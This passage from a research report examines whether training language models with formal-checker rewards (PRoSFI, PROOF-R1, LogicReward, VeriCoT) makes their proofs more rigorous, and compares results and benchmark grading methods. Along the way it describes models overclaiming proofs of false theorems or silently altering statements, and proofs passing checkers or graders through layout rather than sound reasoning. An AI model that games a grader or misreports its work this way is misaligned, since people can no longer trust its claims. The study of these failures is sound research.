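| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 4 points on final answers but by 48 points on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets more final answers right than GPT-5.4 but scores 21 points lower on proofs. So if a formal reward raises a model's final-answer accuracy by a few points, we can infer very little about its proofs.

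The strongest models have since come close to the maximum score on competition proofs. On the 2026 IMO, Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* lists 42 out of 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 for Claude Fable 5, counting each model's best attempt. Aigazine reports that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system, scored 91.9% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, with experts marking the proofs. The best score in late 2025 was 65.7%. MathArena has retired its proof contests, citing saturation and the risk that models have seen the problems.

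This makes the best models poor subjects for an experiment on rigor, at least with olympiad problems. Smaller models still have much room to improve. Qwen 3.6 35B scored 16 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO, the same as the median human contestant, and experiments on formal rewards often use even smaller models.

BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's current tests, isolates false claims, but only at the level of a whole theorem. A model is asked to try to prove a false statement based on recent research. It gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for changing the statement without saying so, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or failed to prove it, and 3 for pointing out that the statement is false. The grader doesn't need to check any difficult mathematics, since every claimed proof is wrong.

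A model that always declined to answer would score 66.7%. On the October 2026 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. The test cleanly measures whether a model claims too much, but a model could do well on it and still skip steps when proving true theorems.

MathArena also tests models on Lean proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%, but Sol did better on BrokenArXiv and on final answers. The best Lean prover is therefore not necessarily the most reliable model in prose. Because the two models come from different companies, this comparison can't show how Lean training affects either of them.

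### Testing with the checker used in training

If a reward depends on a checker's verdict, a higher pass rate from the same checker shows that training optimized the reward, but not how much of the gain comes from more rigorous proofs.

A checker's pass rate can rise without the proofs becoming more rigorous. Suppose half of a model's proofs are rigorous, and the checker passes 90% of those and 40% of the faulty ones, for an overall pass rate of 65%. If training then changes only the layout, making the faulty proofs easier to translate and repair, 70% of them might pass. The overall rate would rise to 80%, with half of the proofs still faulty. The size of that change is hypothetical, but layout did affect how often Gemini's translations compiled in Gui and colleagues' experiment.

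An independent judge, such as the language model that Chen and colleagues use to assess soundness, reduces this problem. The judge must also be the same for every model being compared. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* found that Gemini 2.5 marked the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1, which is about 5% of the scale. Public rankings don't always use the same judge. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* lists a score from a model judge alongside expert-marked ones. It also gives DeepSeekMath-V2 61.9% in one entry and 57.7% in another that reproduces the test.

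Human marks aren't always independent of model graders. For USAMO 2026, three language models graded each proof before people reviewed it. On the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the models had found all the relevant issues. In those proofs, an error that all three models missed would probably not have affected the final score.

### Length and layout

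Formal rewards tend to change how a proof looks. For example, Chen and colleagues' method makes a model label every step and list what it depends on. A grader may score that layout higher even if the reasoning is no better. ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated machinery, even when their central claims were false. It also sometimes deducted marks for omitting trivial steps, so a model could raise its score by including them.

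Short proofs can fool graders too. In GTBench, experts accepted none of the proofs Llama 3.3 70B wrote without step-by-step prompting, while GPT-4o accepted 9% of them. The benchmark's developers suggest that GPT-4o was lenient towards short, wrong proofs that sounded plausible. Adjusting scores for length wouldn't correct this leniency.

Dekoninck and colleagues had a model rewrite every USAMO proof in a standard format before grading. This removes many differences in style, but the model could also repair gaps in a proof, as often happens when proofs are translated into Lean. The researchers checked by hand that the model followed its instructions to preserve the mathematics. A study could also train the comparison model to use the same layout, with a reward that ignores whether the steps are valid. It would then be hard to attribute any remaining difference in expert marks to layout.

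### What a study needs to report

A study that compares two copies of one model, one trained with a formal reward and the other with an outcome reward, needs human experts to grade at least some of the prose proofs. If a learned grader grades most of them, the study should report how well it agrees with the experts separately for each model, since an average over both could hide a bias towards one.

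Besides the total marks, the study should report the number of faults of each type and how often two experts agreed on the type. It should also give the lengths of the proofs and report final-answer accuracy and Lean pass rates separately from the marks for the natural-language proofs.

A comparison of two models also needs enough proofs. Suppose marks on the 0 to 7 scale have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is plausible when many proofs get 0 or 7. With one proof per problem from each model, a study of 145 problems, the size of ProofBench, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1 point in average marks at the 5% significance level. For the same chance of detection, the difference would have to be about 1.5 points with the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench and almost 5 points with the six problems of a single olympiad. Comparing the two models' marks problem by problem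 would make smaller differences detectable, as would collecting several proofs per problem.

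## Controlled experiments on logic problems with checkable steps

In the test described earlier, two copies of one model train with different rewards. The closest existing experiments use logic puzzles with formal premises, and most of their checks run in a logic solver such as Z3 rather than in Lean.

### PRoSFI: full reward only if every step checks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic puzzles from the ProverQA dataset. Each puzzle gives facts and rules about invented people, a few of which are irrelevant, and asks whether a statement is true. In one puzzle, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for hers. The model must decide whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true.

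With PRoSFI, the model reasons in prose and then lists its steps in the format described earlier. In Hattie's puzzle, step s1 cites the two premises about moral courage and concludes, in formal notation, that Hattie stands up for her principles. The next step cites s1 and the premise about respect, and concludes that the statement is false. A step may cite at most four premises or earlier steps, and the last step must match an answer option. Lean, Z3 or another prover called Prover9 then checks each step separately. Step s1 names two rules, although the prompt specifies one, and the reward does not penalize this.

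PRoSFI gives a correct answer a reward of 1.0 if every step passes and only 0.3 otherwise, so the model can still learn from puzzles it always answers correctly. If all eight attempts at a puzzle are correct, an outcome reward gives each an advantage of zero. If two of the eight also have fully verified steps, PRoSFI gives those two an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58.

The researchers trained the comparison model with an outcome reward of 1.0 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. Both models trained on 769 puzzles. The researchers tested them on 64 hard ProverQA puzzles and 128 even harder ones, called ProverQA-Extra, with 16 responses to each. They repeated the experiment on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth and the model must work out who does which, using puzzles with three to seven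 people for training. The table shows percentages of all responses. A sound response has both a right answer and valid reasoning.

| Test set | Outcome reward: right answer | Outcome reward: sound | PRoSFI: right answer | PRoSFI: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA-Hard | 91.31 | 21.97 | 92.97 | 76.07 |
| ProverQA-Extra | 86.96 | 11.87 | 91.94 | 56.10 |
| Knights and Knaves, 2 people | 99.63 | 64.81 | 99.75 | 86.56 |
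| Knights and Knaves, 5 people | 98.13 | 61.75 | 99.63 | 90.44 |
| Knights and Knaves, 8 people | 94.25 | 47.94 | 97.38 | 80.94 |

On ProverQA-Hard, the outcome-trained and PRoSFI-trained models are almost equally accurate, but PRoSFI's soundness is 54 points higher. Before training, the model answered 46.0% of these puzzles correctly and 9.0% soundly, so about a fifth of its right answers had valid reasoning. Outcome training doubled the number of right answers, but only about a quarter of them had valid reasoning, compared with about four fifths after PRoSFI training.

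The outcome-trained model's mistakes resemble the unjustified steps in informal proofs. In one puzzle it went from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless". In another it concluded that a person had overcome a challenge because he was facing adversity and either staying motivated or pursuing his goals. Neither inference follows from the puzzle's premises, but both sound sensible, which is probably why the model makes them.

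The soundness figures are based on judgments by the language model GPT-OSS-120B. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand. It was right about all ten responses from the outcome-trained model but slightly too strict with PRoSFI's ten, faulting one for an unnecessary premise and another for a misnamed rule. A response that doesn't name its rules can't be faulted for misnaming them, so this strictness should shrink PRoSFI's lead, if it has any effect. But the judge seems to have passed only four of the 20 responses, so the check provides little evidence about how often it passes bad reasoning.

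### When the model writes the Lean itself

A third copy of the model had to write a complete Lean proof after its prose, with the same reward levels as PRoSFI. This version comes closest to ordinary training with Lean.

It earned the full reward in only 13.77% of responses on ProverQA-Hard and 4.35% on ProverQA-Extra. When a proof compiled, it was usually a single call to a tactic such as `simp`, which simplifies expressions automatically. A proof like that would pass regardless of the prose, so the reward depended very little on the model's written reasoning.

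The paper's text says that accuracy and soundness both fell compared with outcome training, but its results table shows this only for ProverQA-Extra, where accuracy fell from 86.96% to 83.15% and soundness from 11.87% to 10.45%. On ProverQA-Hard both rose, accuracy to 92.29% and soundness from 21.97% to 33.11%. With 64 test puzzles and no repeated training runs in the table, the 11-point rise in soundness could easily be chance, so it is at most weak evidence that writing Lean improves the accompanying prose.

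### Was it the format or the reward?

PRoSFI's main comparison changes the prompt as well as the reward. PRoSFI's prompt includes a formal version of every premise, an instruction to make steps as small as possible, and the answer options "true" and "false". The outcome-trained model's prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, has the premises in English only, although the main text says it included formal premises too. It also has the option "uncertain", even though the researchers had removed every puzzle with that answer. A model that must write small steps and cite a source for each might reason more soundly with any reward. The comparison lacks a control model trained with PRoSFI's prompt and an outcome reward.

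*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind. The researchers trained one model to write prose, with an outcome reward. They trained a second with the same reward to write in a mixed format, where each step has a prose explanation and a formal statement that Z3 can check. A third also wrote in the mixed format but received extra reward based on Z3's checks. The table gives the percentage of right answers for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on ZebraLogic (grid puzzles about who lives in which house), AR-LSAT (questions from a law school admission test) and Knights and Knaves.

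| Training | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, prose | 67.28 | 29.13 | 74.28 |
| Outcome reward, mixed format | 66.14 | 66.52 | 76.57 |
| Solver-based reward, mixed format | 73.71 | 72.17 | 88.71 |

On AR-LSAT, the format alone added 37 points and the solver-based reward only 6 more. On the other two sets, the format made little difference, while the reward added 8 and 12 points. Since format can have a very large effect, we can't safely credit all of PRoSFI's 54 points to its reward. However, Ali and colleagues' gains are in final-answer accuracy. They measured the validity of steps only for versions of their own reward, not for the outcome-trained models.

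Zhang and colleagues provide the missing measurements with a method called PROOF-R1. All the models they trained write steps in the same format, which they learn in the same short initial training, and share the same settings.

### PROOF-R1: a separate score for each step

PROOF-R1 uses the search for counterexamples described earlier. If D₁, …, Dₖ are the statements a step cites and c is its conclusion, Z3 tests

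D₁ ∧ … ∧ Dₖ ∧ ¬c

and the step is valid if no assignment makes this whole expression true. The program keeps one list of valid conclusions and a second, stricter list of those that also apply their named rule correctly. A step that cites a rejected conclusion fails too, even if its own logic is fine.

A badly formed step scores 0, and a well-formed step whose conclusion doesn't follow scores 0.1. A valid step scores 0.3 if it misapplies its rule or adds nothing, for instance by repeating an earlier conclusion. A step that passes every test scores 1.0. The program then combines this score R with the outcome reward:

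A = 3(R − b) + mA₀

Here b is a running average of recent scores for steps using the same rule, kept between 0.3 and 0.7. A₀ is the usual GRPO advantage for a right or wrong answer, and m is 1 if the final answer depends on the step and 0 otherwise.

Suppose b is 0.5 and six of eight attempts get the right answer, which gives each of those six an outcome advantage of about +0.58. Ordinary outcome training would reinforce every step in those six attempts equally. Before some further scaling, PROOF-R1 gives about +2.08 to a fully correct step that supports the answer and about −0.62 to an invalid step, so the invalid step becomes less likely even though the answer was right.

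The researchers report two percentages. The formal verification rate, which they take from another solver-based training method, LogicReward, is the share of steps that are valid. The rule verification rate is the share that correctly apply the rule they name. A big leap to a true conclusion can pass the validity test but fail the rule test, so the rule rate is the closer match to unjustified steps in an informal proof. However, a step also fails the rule test if its only error is naming the wrong rule. These are the results on ProverQA's hard puzzles.

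| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: valid steps | Qwen2.5-7B: rule correct | Qwen3-8B: valid steps | Qwen3-8B: rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 48.85 | 6.03 | 91.06 | 73.26 |
| PRoSFI's reward | 47.84 | 8.34 | 92.88 | 84.92 |
| PROOF-R1 without step checks | 40.16 | 11.65 | 82.52 | 57.73 |
| PROOF-R1 without limits on outcome credit | 44.18 | 16.69 | 93.55 | 85.71 |
| PROOF-R1 | 58.74 | 19.38 | 93.55 | 90.22 |

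Removing the step checks from PROOF-R1 lowers Qwen3-8B's formal verification rate by 11 points and its rule verification rate by 32 points. Accuracy falls only from 92.63% to 90.28%. Since the format and the rest of the method stay the same, this is the clearest evidence in these experiments that checking steps during training improves them.

Comparing PROOF-R1 with its version without step checks overstates the advantage over ordinary outcome training. That version did worse than a plain outcome reward, possibly because it gives outcome credit only to the formal steps behind the answer, not to the reasoning before them. Compared with the plain outcome reward, full PROOF-R1 raised the rule verification rate by 17 points and the formal verification rate by 2.5. PRoSFI's simpler reward raised them by 12 and 2 points, respectively. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's steps were valid to begin with, so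 the formal rewards mostly taught it to take steps that each apply one rule properly.

Small gains per step add up over a whole proof. If steps failed independently, every step of a ten-step proof would be valid about 39% of the time with the outcome reward and 51% with PROOF-R1. Every step would use rules correctly about 4% of the time with the outcome reward and 36% with PROOF-R1. All four true figures are probably higher, because one rejected conclusion can make several later steps fail, which concentrates failures in fewer proofs.

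But none of these percentages measures prose. PROOF-R1's models write free-form reasoning before the list of formal steps, but training applies each step's advantage only to that step's tokens. The free-form reasoning gets no advantage, and neither measure covers it. It may still improve, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that. PRoSFI applies its reward to the whole response and has a judge assess the reasoning, so it remains the better evidence about prose, even though the effects of its format and reward are confounded.

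### Puzzles from other sources

Zhang and colleagues also tested models trained on ProverQA on two other sets of puzzles. People wrote FOLIO's puzzles, some of which need rules about "all" and "some" that were missing from the training. On 51 FOLIO problems with three responses each, training Qwen3-8B with PROOF-R1 raised its formal verification rate from 64.46% to 82.58% and its rule verification rate from 38.87% to 59.70%. The gains were at least as large for steps that used the unfamiliar rules. On ProofWriter, whose puzzles consist of facts and rules in simple English, the formal verification rate rose from 77.07% to 97.57% and the rule verification rate from 51.78% to 85.46%.

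Training the model to imitate verified proofs from ProverQA instead lowered both rates on ProofWriter and left FOLIO's almost unchanged. This suggests that the model learned more from PROOF-R1 than how to lay out ProverQA answers. But the transfer tests didn't include the outcome-trained model, which might have improved as well. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B also gained much less on FOLIO, where its formal verification rate rose only from 68.97% to 69.30%.

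### A rerun of PRoSFI with much lower scores

The two papers report very different results for PRoSFI on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues report 92.97% correct answers on ProverQA-Hard. Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt the method from its description because the original code was not public, report 38.61% on ProverQA's hard puzzles. A mistake in rebuilding PRoSFI can't be the whole explanation, because plain outcome training also did far worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with 23.45% compared with Chen and colleagues' 91.31%. None of the methods Zhang and colleagues compared with PROOF-R1 on this model got much above 40%, and PROOF-R1 got 44.89%, so the main cause must be something these models shared.

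One possible explanation is the amount of training. The original run made 960 updates with a batch size of 64. If the batch size counts puzzles, the model made about 61,000 attempts, which is about 80 passes through its 769 puzzles. The rerun made 1,098 updates with eight puzzles each, or about 8,800 attempts, a seventh as many, in three passes through a larger set. The rerun also used LoRA, which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Chen and colleagues don't mention LoRA. The rerun's prompt also asked for "brief" reasoning, which may have hurt performance on hard puzzles.

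Too little training doesn't easily explain the rerun's 23.45% accuracy, since guessing between "true" and "false" would score 50%. Either the rerun's puzzles offered more than two options, or many responses lost credit for another reason, such as a final step that didn't exactly match an option. The rerun's sample output chooses "option_3", which fits the first explanation. No experiment tests which explanation is right, so the rerun neither confirms nor refutes the original accuracy figure.

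The rerun shows that PRoSFI's reward is likely to fail when the model almost never writes a response in which every step passes. The model then rarely earns the 1.0 reward, so the reward mostly just separates right answers (0.3) from wrong ones (0.1). Once GRPO rescales the rewards within a group, this is the same as an outcome reward. In the rerun, only about half of Qwen2.5-7B's steps were valid, and that share ended up about the same with PRoSFI's reward as with outcome training. Qwen3-8B started out much better, and the reward clearly helped it.

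### Outcome training with mostly valid steps

Outcome rewards don't always leave reasoning as poor as in the original PRoSFI experiment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained Qwen3-4B on synthetic logic puzzles and rewarded only the final answer. They then gave it 500 new puzzles, collected four responses to each, and audited the 1,768 responses with correct answers. A program extracted every plain assertion of the form "Alice is (not) something", and a theorem prover found that 94.6% of these assertions, which numbered about 89,000, followed from the puzzle's facts. In 89.4% of the responses, the final answer also followed from the model's earlier assertions.

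This result is closer than it seems to the 22% soundness of PRoSFI's outcome-trained model, because the audit counts single assertions, while soundness requires a whole response to be valid. The audited responses contained 50.5 assertions on average, of which about 2.7 didn't follow. If those were spread at random, only about 6% of responses would have none. They are probably concentrated in fewer responses, but many responses with right answers must still have contained at least one.

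The audit is also more lenient about missing reasons, because an assertion passes if it follows from the puzzle's facts, even if the model gives no argument for it. Proof B, which says that a product of three consecutive integers is "clearly" divisible by 6, would pass a test like this. The 94.6% is therefore evidence about false claims, but provides very little evidence about unjustified steps. The audit can also be too strict, because the program that extracts assertions can't follow every valid argument, so the researchers treat the 10.6% of answers without support as an upper limit.

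The puzzles may explain part of the difference. ProverQA describes people in ordinary words, so a model can use common sense to infer "selfless" from "community-oriented". The audited puzzles prevent such inferences by using random strings, as in "Alice is abcde". They also offer four candidate answers, designed so that each takes similar effort to confirm or rule out. A guess is right 25% of the time instead of 50%, so an outcome reward reinforces fewer lucky guesses. On a well-designed puzzle, careful reasoning may be the easiest way to get the answer right.

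Wang and colleagues did not audit the model before training, so we can't tell whether the outcome reward improved its steps, and they had no model trained with a formal reward. They trained their comparison model to imitate correct proofs. It did better than the outcome-trained model in the audit on the puzzles, with 98.2% of its assertions following from the facts. But its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.39% to 24.08%, while the outcome-trained model's average rose to 55.72%.

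One of their examples suggests that outcome training on logic can also make mathematical writing more careful. The problem is to count the integers k from −500 to 500 for which log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. The equation reduces to the quadratic x² + (4 − k)x + 4 = 0. The untrained model counted only the values of k that make the discriminant zero, 0 and 8, and answered 2. A logic-trained model also considered the case where the quadratic has two roots but only one makes the logarithms defined. This happens for all 500 negative values of k, which together with k = 8 gives the correct answer of 501. The logic-trained model was right in seven of eight attempts, and the untrained model in none. The researchers chose this example to illustrate an improvement, so it doesn't show how common such improvements are.

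### What counts as a good step

A solver can check steps for different properties, and the choice of which to reward affects what the model learns. Ali and colleagues reward steps that are both valid and novel. A step is valid if it follows from the puzzle's clues and general rules, such as one person per house. It is novel if it doesn't just restate a clue and doesn't follow from the model's earlier steps and the general rules alone.

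For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on ZebraLogic, 99% of the steps that Z3 could read were valid in both solved and failed puzzles. When the novelty reward was removed but the penalty for contradictions was kept, validity in failed puzzles fell to 82%, and contradictions rose from 0.46 to 6.77 per 100 steps. With both removed, there were 2.52 contradictions per 100 steps, so the penalty on its own was associated with more contradictions. The researchers suggest that a penalty gives the model no guidance on what to do instead.

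Novelty isn't the same as rigor, though. In one of their examples, a model places Bob in House 2 and then rules out House 3 for Alice. "Alice lives in House 1" follows from those steps and the one-person-per-house rule, so it isn't novel by their definition, but a reader would still want to see it. The novelty reward shortened successful solutions from about 35 steps to 22. Some of the steps removed were surely repetition, but this reward gives the model no reason to keep steps that only help a reader follow the argument.

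These models also translate the clues into formal notation themselves, and Z3 checks the steps against that translation. If a model mistranslates a clue, its later steps can be valid deductions from a wrong premise. Ali and colleagues classify 84 of the unsolved ZebraLogic puzzles as consistent with the solver, so passing the solver's checks doesn't guarantee a correct solution. PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 avoid this problem by supplying the formal premises, but a model writing an ordinary proof isn't given any.

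### Shared checkers, small models and short proofs

PROOF-R1 has the measurement problem described earlier, because the same checks score its steps in training and in the tests. Zhang and colleagues reran the tests on 6,129 responses from Qwen2.5-7B with two other solvers and with Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. All gave exactly the same verification rates. GPT-5.5, which saw neither the solvers' verdicts nor which model had written a step, agreed with the solvers on 99.7% of a sample after weighting. A bug in Z3 is therefore very unlikely to explain the gains. But all these checkers read the same formal steps, so none could have detected prose that didn't match them. PRoSFI's judge is more independent, because it is a language model that had no part in the training.

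All the models trained in these experiments are small, with between 1.7 billion and about 14 billion parameters. The size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the starting model. After outcome training alone, 49% of Qwen2.5-7B's steps on hard puzzles were valid, compared with 91% of Qwen3-8B's. A current large model would presumably start higher still on these puzzles, so a formal reward would have little to correct. The model would have more room to improve on difficult mathematics, but complete formal premises are harder to supply there.

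The proofs are short too, and soundness drops as the problems get harder. From ProverQA-Hard to ProverQA-Extra, the PRoSFI model's accuracy fell only from 92.97% to 91.94%, while its soundness fell from 76.07% to 56.10%. On Knights and Knaves, soundness was about 90% with three to six people but 81% with eight, one more person than in the training puzzles. On the harder puzzles, a formal reward led to much better reasoning than outcome training did, but checking only the answers would not have shown how much worse that reasoning was than on the easier ones.

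## Experiments that translate free prose and reward the result

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 train on puzzles with formal premises, and the model writes formal steps for the checker. An ordinary proof has neither formal premises nor formal steps, so another program, usually a second language model, has to translate the prose before a proof assistant can check it. Several groups have trained models using the proof assistant's verdicts on these translations as rewards. Most report better answers, but only one had people compare a trained model's reasoning with another model's.

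### Sorting solutions instead of rewarding attempts

Translation is slow, so most of these groups avoid online reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every new attempt. They collect a fixed set of solutions, translate and check each one, and then train in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the best solutions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of solutions to the same problem. If y₊ is the solution that did better in the check and y₋ the one that did worse, the loss is

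−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability the model assigns to a solution y, π₀(y) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model made before this stage, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of y₊ relative to that of y₋.

DPO compares whole solutions. If y₊ justifies a bound that y₋ only asserts, training favors the justification, but it also favors every other difference between the two, such as shorter sentences or numbered steps. The solutions also often come from a stronger model than the one being trained. If the stronger model never writes "clearly" in place of an argument, training on its solutions does little to correct a small model's habit of doing so.

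### Lean's verdicts on word problems

Among these studies, only *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* translates mathematical prose into Lean. Its training method is called Reinforcement Learning from Theorem Prover Feedback, but it consists of fine-tuning followed by DPO, with Lean's verdicts in place of human preferences.

The researchers had a language model write new problems based on two existing sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). GPT-4o translated each problem into Lean and back into English, then compared the result with the original. About 30% of a sample of 2,000 problems failed at this stage. Two versions of GPT-4o solved the remaining problems, and GPT-4o translated the solutions into Lean. After the rounds of error messages described earlier, 87% of the translations ran.

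If Lean verified both solutions to a problem, both went into the fine-tuning set. If it verified one and refuted the other, the two became a DPO pair. The researchers discarded problems where Lean refuted both. The whole training set had only 3,508 examples.

The table shows the percentage of right answers for five small models before and after training. All the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning.

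| Model | MultiArith | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.78 → 97.78 | 82.38 → 83.75 | 44.00 → 46.00 | 20.03 → 19.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.78 → 98.33 | 75.93 → 77.22 | 42.60 → 45.00 | 12.46 → 14.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.44 → 59.44 | 10.33 → 16.70 | 2.60 → 3.20 | 1.93 → 1.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.22 → 67.78 | 37.36 → 36.52 | 16.20 → 15.00 | 2.08 → 2.23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.33 → 98.33 | 79.73 → 80.18 | 33.20 → 33.20 | 11.28 → 11.57 |

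The largest gain is 20 points, for Llama 2 on MultiArith, a set of short arithmetic problems. Llama 2 is an old model and got only 10% of GSM8K right beforehand. On the two harder sets, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the changes range from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.4. All of these scores measure final answers. On the harder sets, GPT-4o mini compared only the last two sentences of each response with the correct answer, so the quality of the earlier reasoning couldn't directly affect the score.

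A further experiment with Llama-3.1-8B suggests that Lean's verdicts made little difference at the imitation stage. Before fine-tuning, the model got 82.38% of GSM8K right. Imitating only verified solutions lowered this to 81.55%, and imitating only rejected ones lowered it to 80.87%, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems. Adding DPO to training on the verified solutions raised accuracy to 83.75%. The DPO pairs therefore seem more useful than the verified solutions alone, but the study has no DPO run with pairs ranked another way, such as by a learned grader.

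On these fairly easy problems, Lean's verdicts were reasonably accurate. The researchers labelled 54 solutions by hand, and according to the printed results, Lean passed 91% of the good ones and 26% of the bad ones. However, the number of good solutions should be the same whichever judge is used, and the table implies 35 for Lean and 32 for the language model o1-mini. If the table's rows and columns are the wrong way round, the number is 37 for both, and Lean passed 86% of the good solutions and 18% of the bad ones. In the notation used earlier, a is then about 0.86 and b about 0.18, compared with 0.68 and 0.41 for o1-mini.

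That would be a strong training signal, but the sample leaves out solutions that GPT-4o couldn't get to run in Lean. Each solution also has only a single label, which doesn't show how often Lean passed solutions with a missing reason.

### Writing hidden assumptions into the text

If a translator silently repairs a gap in the reasoning, the checker can't detect the gap. In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) write the repair into the reasoning instead. They work with logic puzzles and everyday inferences, and check steps with the proof assistant Isabelle. One example starts from the premise that a man gives a speech at a costume party and concludes that a man is public speaking. Isabelle can't derive the conclusion because the premise doesn't state that giving a speech is public speaking.

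Their technique, "soft unification", has a language model state the missing assumption as part of the step. In this example, the model first adds that anyone who gives a speech is speaking. Isabelle still rejects the step, so the model reads the error message and tries again. Isabelle accepts the second version, which adds instead that a man who gives a speech is public speaking.

Without soft unification, only 13.5% of the reasoning had valid syntax in Isabelle, and 11.9% passed the logical check. Soft unification raised these figures to 39.5% and 27.3%, and revision with error messages raised them to 72.6% and 50.8%.

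Such text spells out its assumptions, so training on it could make a model's own reasoning more explicit. In mathematics, though, the missing assumption may be the theorem itself. For example, Proof B would pass if the language model added the assumption that every product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6. The reader would see the claim on its own line but would still have no reason to believe it.

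The scoring can also favor text that Isabelle can't parse. Each step's score is the average of two marks. The first measures how closely the premises it cites resemble the ones given. The second is 1 if Isabelle accepts the inference and 0 if it rejects it, but when the syntax is invalid, it is the average probability that the language model gave to the words of the step. A fluent, confident sentence that can't be translated into valid syntax could therefore get close to 1 on the second mark, while a clear statement with a gap gets 0. Vague passages are the hardest to translate, so this rule may reward vagueness. With soft unification but no revision, about 60% of the reasoning had invalid syntax.

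The total score gives equal weight to the steps and the final answer. A response that cites its premises perfectly and gets the right answer scores 0.75 even if Isabelle rejects every inference, while a response with perfect steps and a wrong answer scores 0.5. Xu and colleagues scored eight responses to each of about 6,000 questions, five from Qwen3-8B and three from GPT-4o, and added revised versions of some. They fine-tuned on the highest-scoring response to each question, then used DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They leave online reinforcement learning to future work because checking is slow.

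*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) deals with hidden assumptions in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each reasoning step into logic for the Z3 solver. If a step neither follows from what came before nor contradicts it, Claude looks for a premise that would support the step, either in the source document or in common sense. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" follows from Charlie's birth in 2005 only with the extra premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. If Claude can't find such a premise, the system reports the step as ungrounded.

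A language model judged 84% to 93% of the added common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, and only 77% to 81% necessary. For fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues kept only reasoning that passed both Z3 and this judge.

### Better answers, and one reading of the reasoning

Xu and colleagues report that their method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on eight test sets from 82.3% to 85.5%, while OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 83.5%. Accuracy rose by 26 points on the FOLIO puzzles but fell by almost 5 points on LogiQA, which uses civil-service exam questions.

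The researchers also trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B with other rewards. The copy trained on data chosen by final answers alone averaged 59.6%, compared with 71.4% for LogicReward. Removing Isabelle's part of the LogicReward score lowered its average to 62.5%. A learned grader that scores individual steps gave 66.0%, 5.4 points below LogicReward. But the plain averages of the eight scores printed for each method are 68.9% for LogicReward and 67.3% for the learned grader, a gap of only 1.5 points. The paper doesn't explain why its reported averages differ from these. LogicReward's training data also included the revised responses, so its lead isn't due to the scoring alone.

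The advantage almost disappeared on mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, which were not used in training, the outcome-trained copy scored 81.8% and the LogicReward copy 82.4%, a difference of three problems.

To test whether the reasoning had improved, Xu and colleagues sampled 100 correct responses and graded them by hand. They counted a response as unfaithful if it misused a premise, made an invalid inference, left out a critical step, took a shortcut or relied on an unsupported assumption. These criteria are close to this report's definition of rigor, and of these studies, this one comes closest to having experts grade the prose.

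LogicReward's Qwen model passed 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the original Qwen3-8B and 43% for DeepSeek-R1-8B. If each figure comes from 100 responses, the 95% margin of error on the 11-point gain over Qwen3-8B is about ±13 points, so chance could explain the gain. The paper doesn't report who marked the responses or whether they knew which model had written each one. The sample also includes only responses with correct answers. Because the trained model gets some harder questions right, its reasoning could look worse than it would if the models were compared on the same questions.

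The test also lacks a model trained on outcome rewards. LogicReward trained Qwen to imitate selected responses, some of them from GPT-4o, and this imitation could have improved its reasoning even without Isabelle. The researchers had already trained copies of Llama on outcome rewards, so they could have made the missing comparison by marking another couple of hundred responses.

Feng and colleagues include a better control at the fine-tuning stage, but they measure reasoning with their own system, VeriCoT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate either a random selection of Claude's reasoning or only examples that had passed VeriCoT's checks. The table gives the percentage of responses that pass VeriCoT and the percentage with right answers, for biomedical questions (BioASQ) and logic puzzles (ProofWriter).

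| Training | BioASQ: passes | BioASQ: right answer | ProofWriter: passes | ProofWriter: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 77.4 | 21.8 | 47.5 |
| Random examples | 22.9 | 78.5 | 24.6 | 47.3 |
| Verified examples | 22.9 | 79.7 | 23.2 | 51.1 |
| Verified examples, then DPO | 26.8 | 79.4 | 27.8 | 51.8 |

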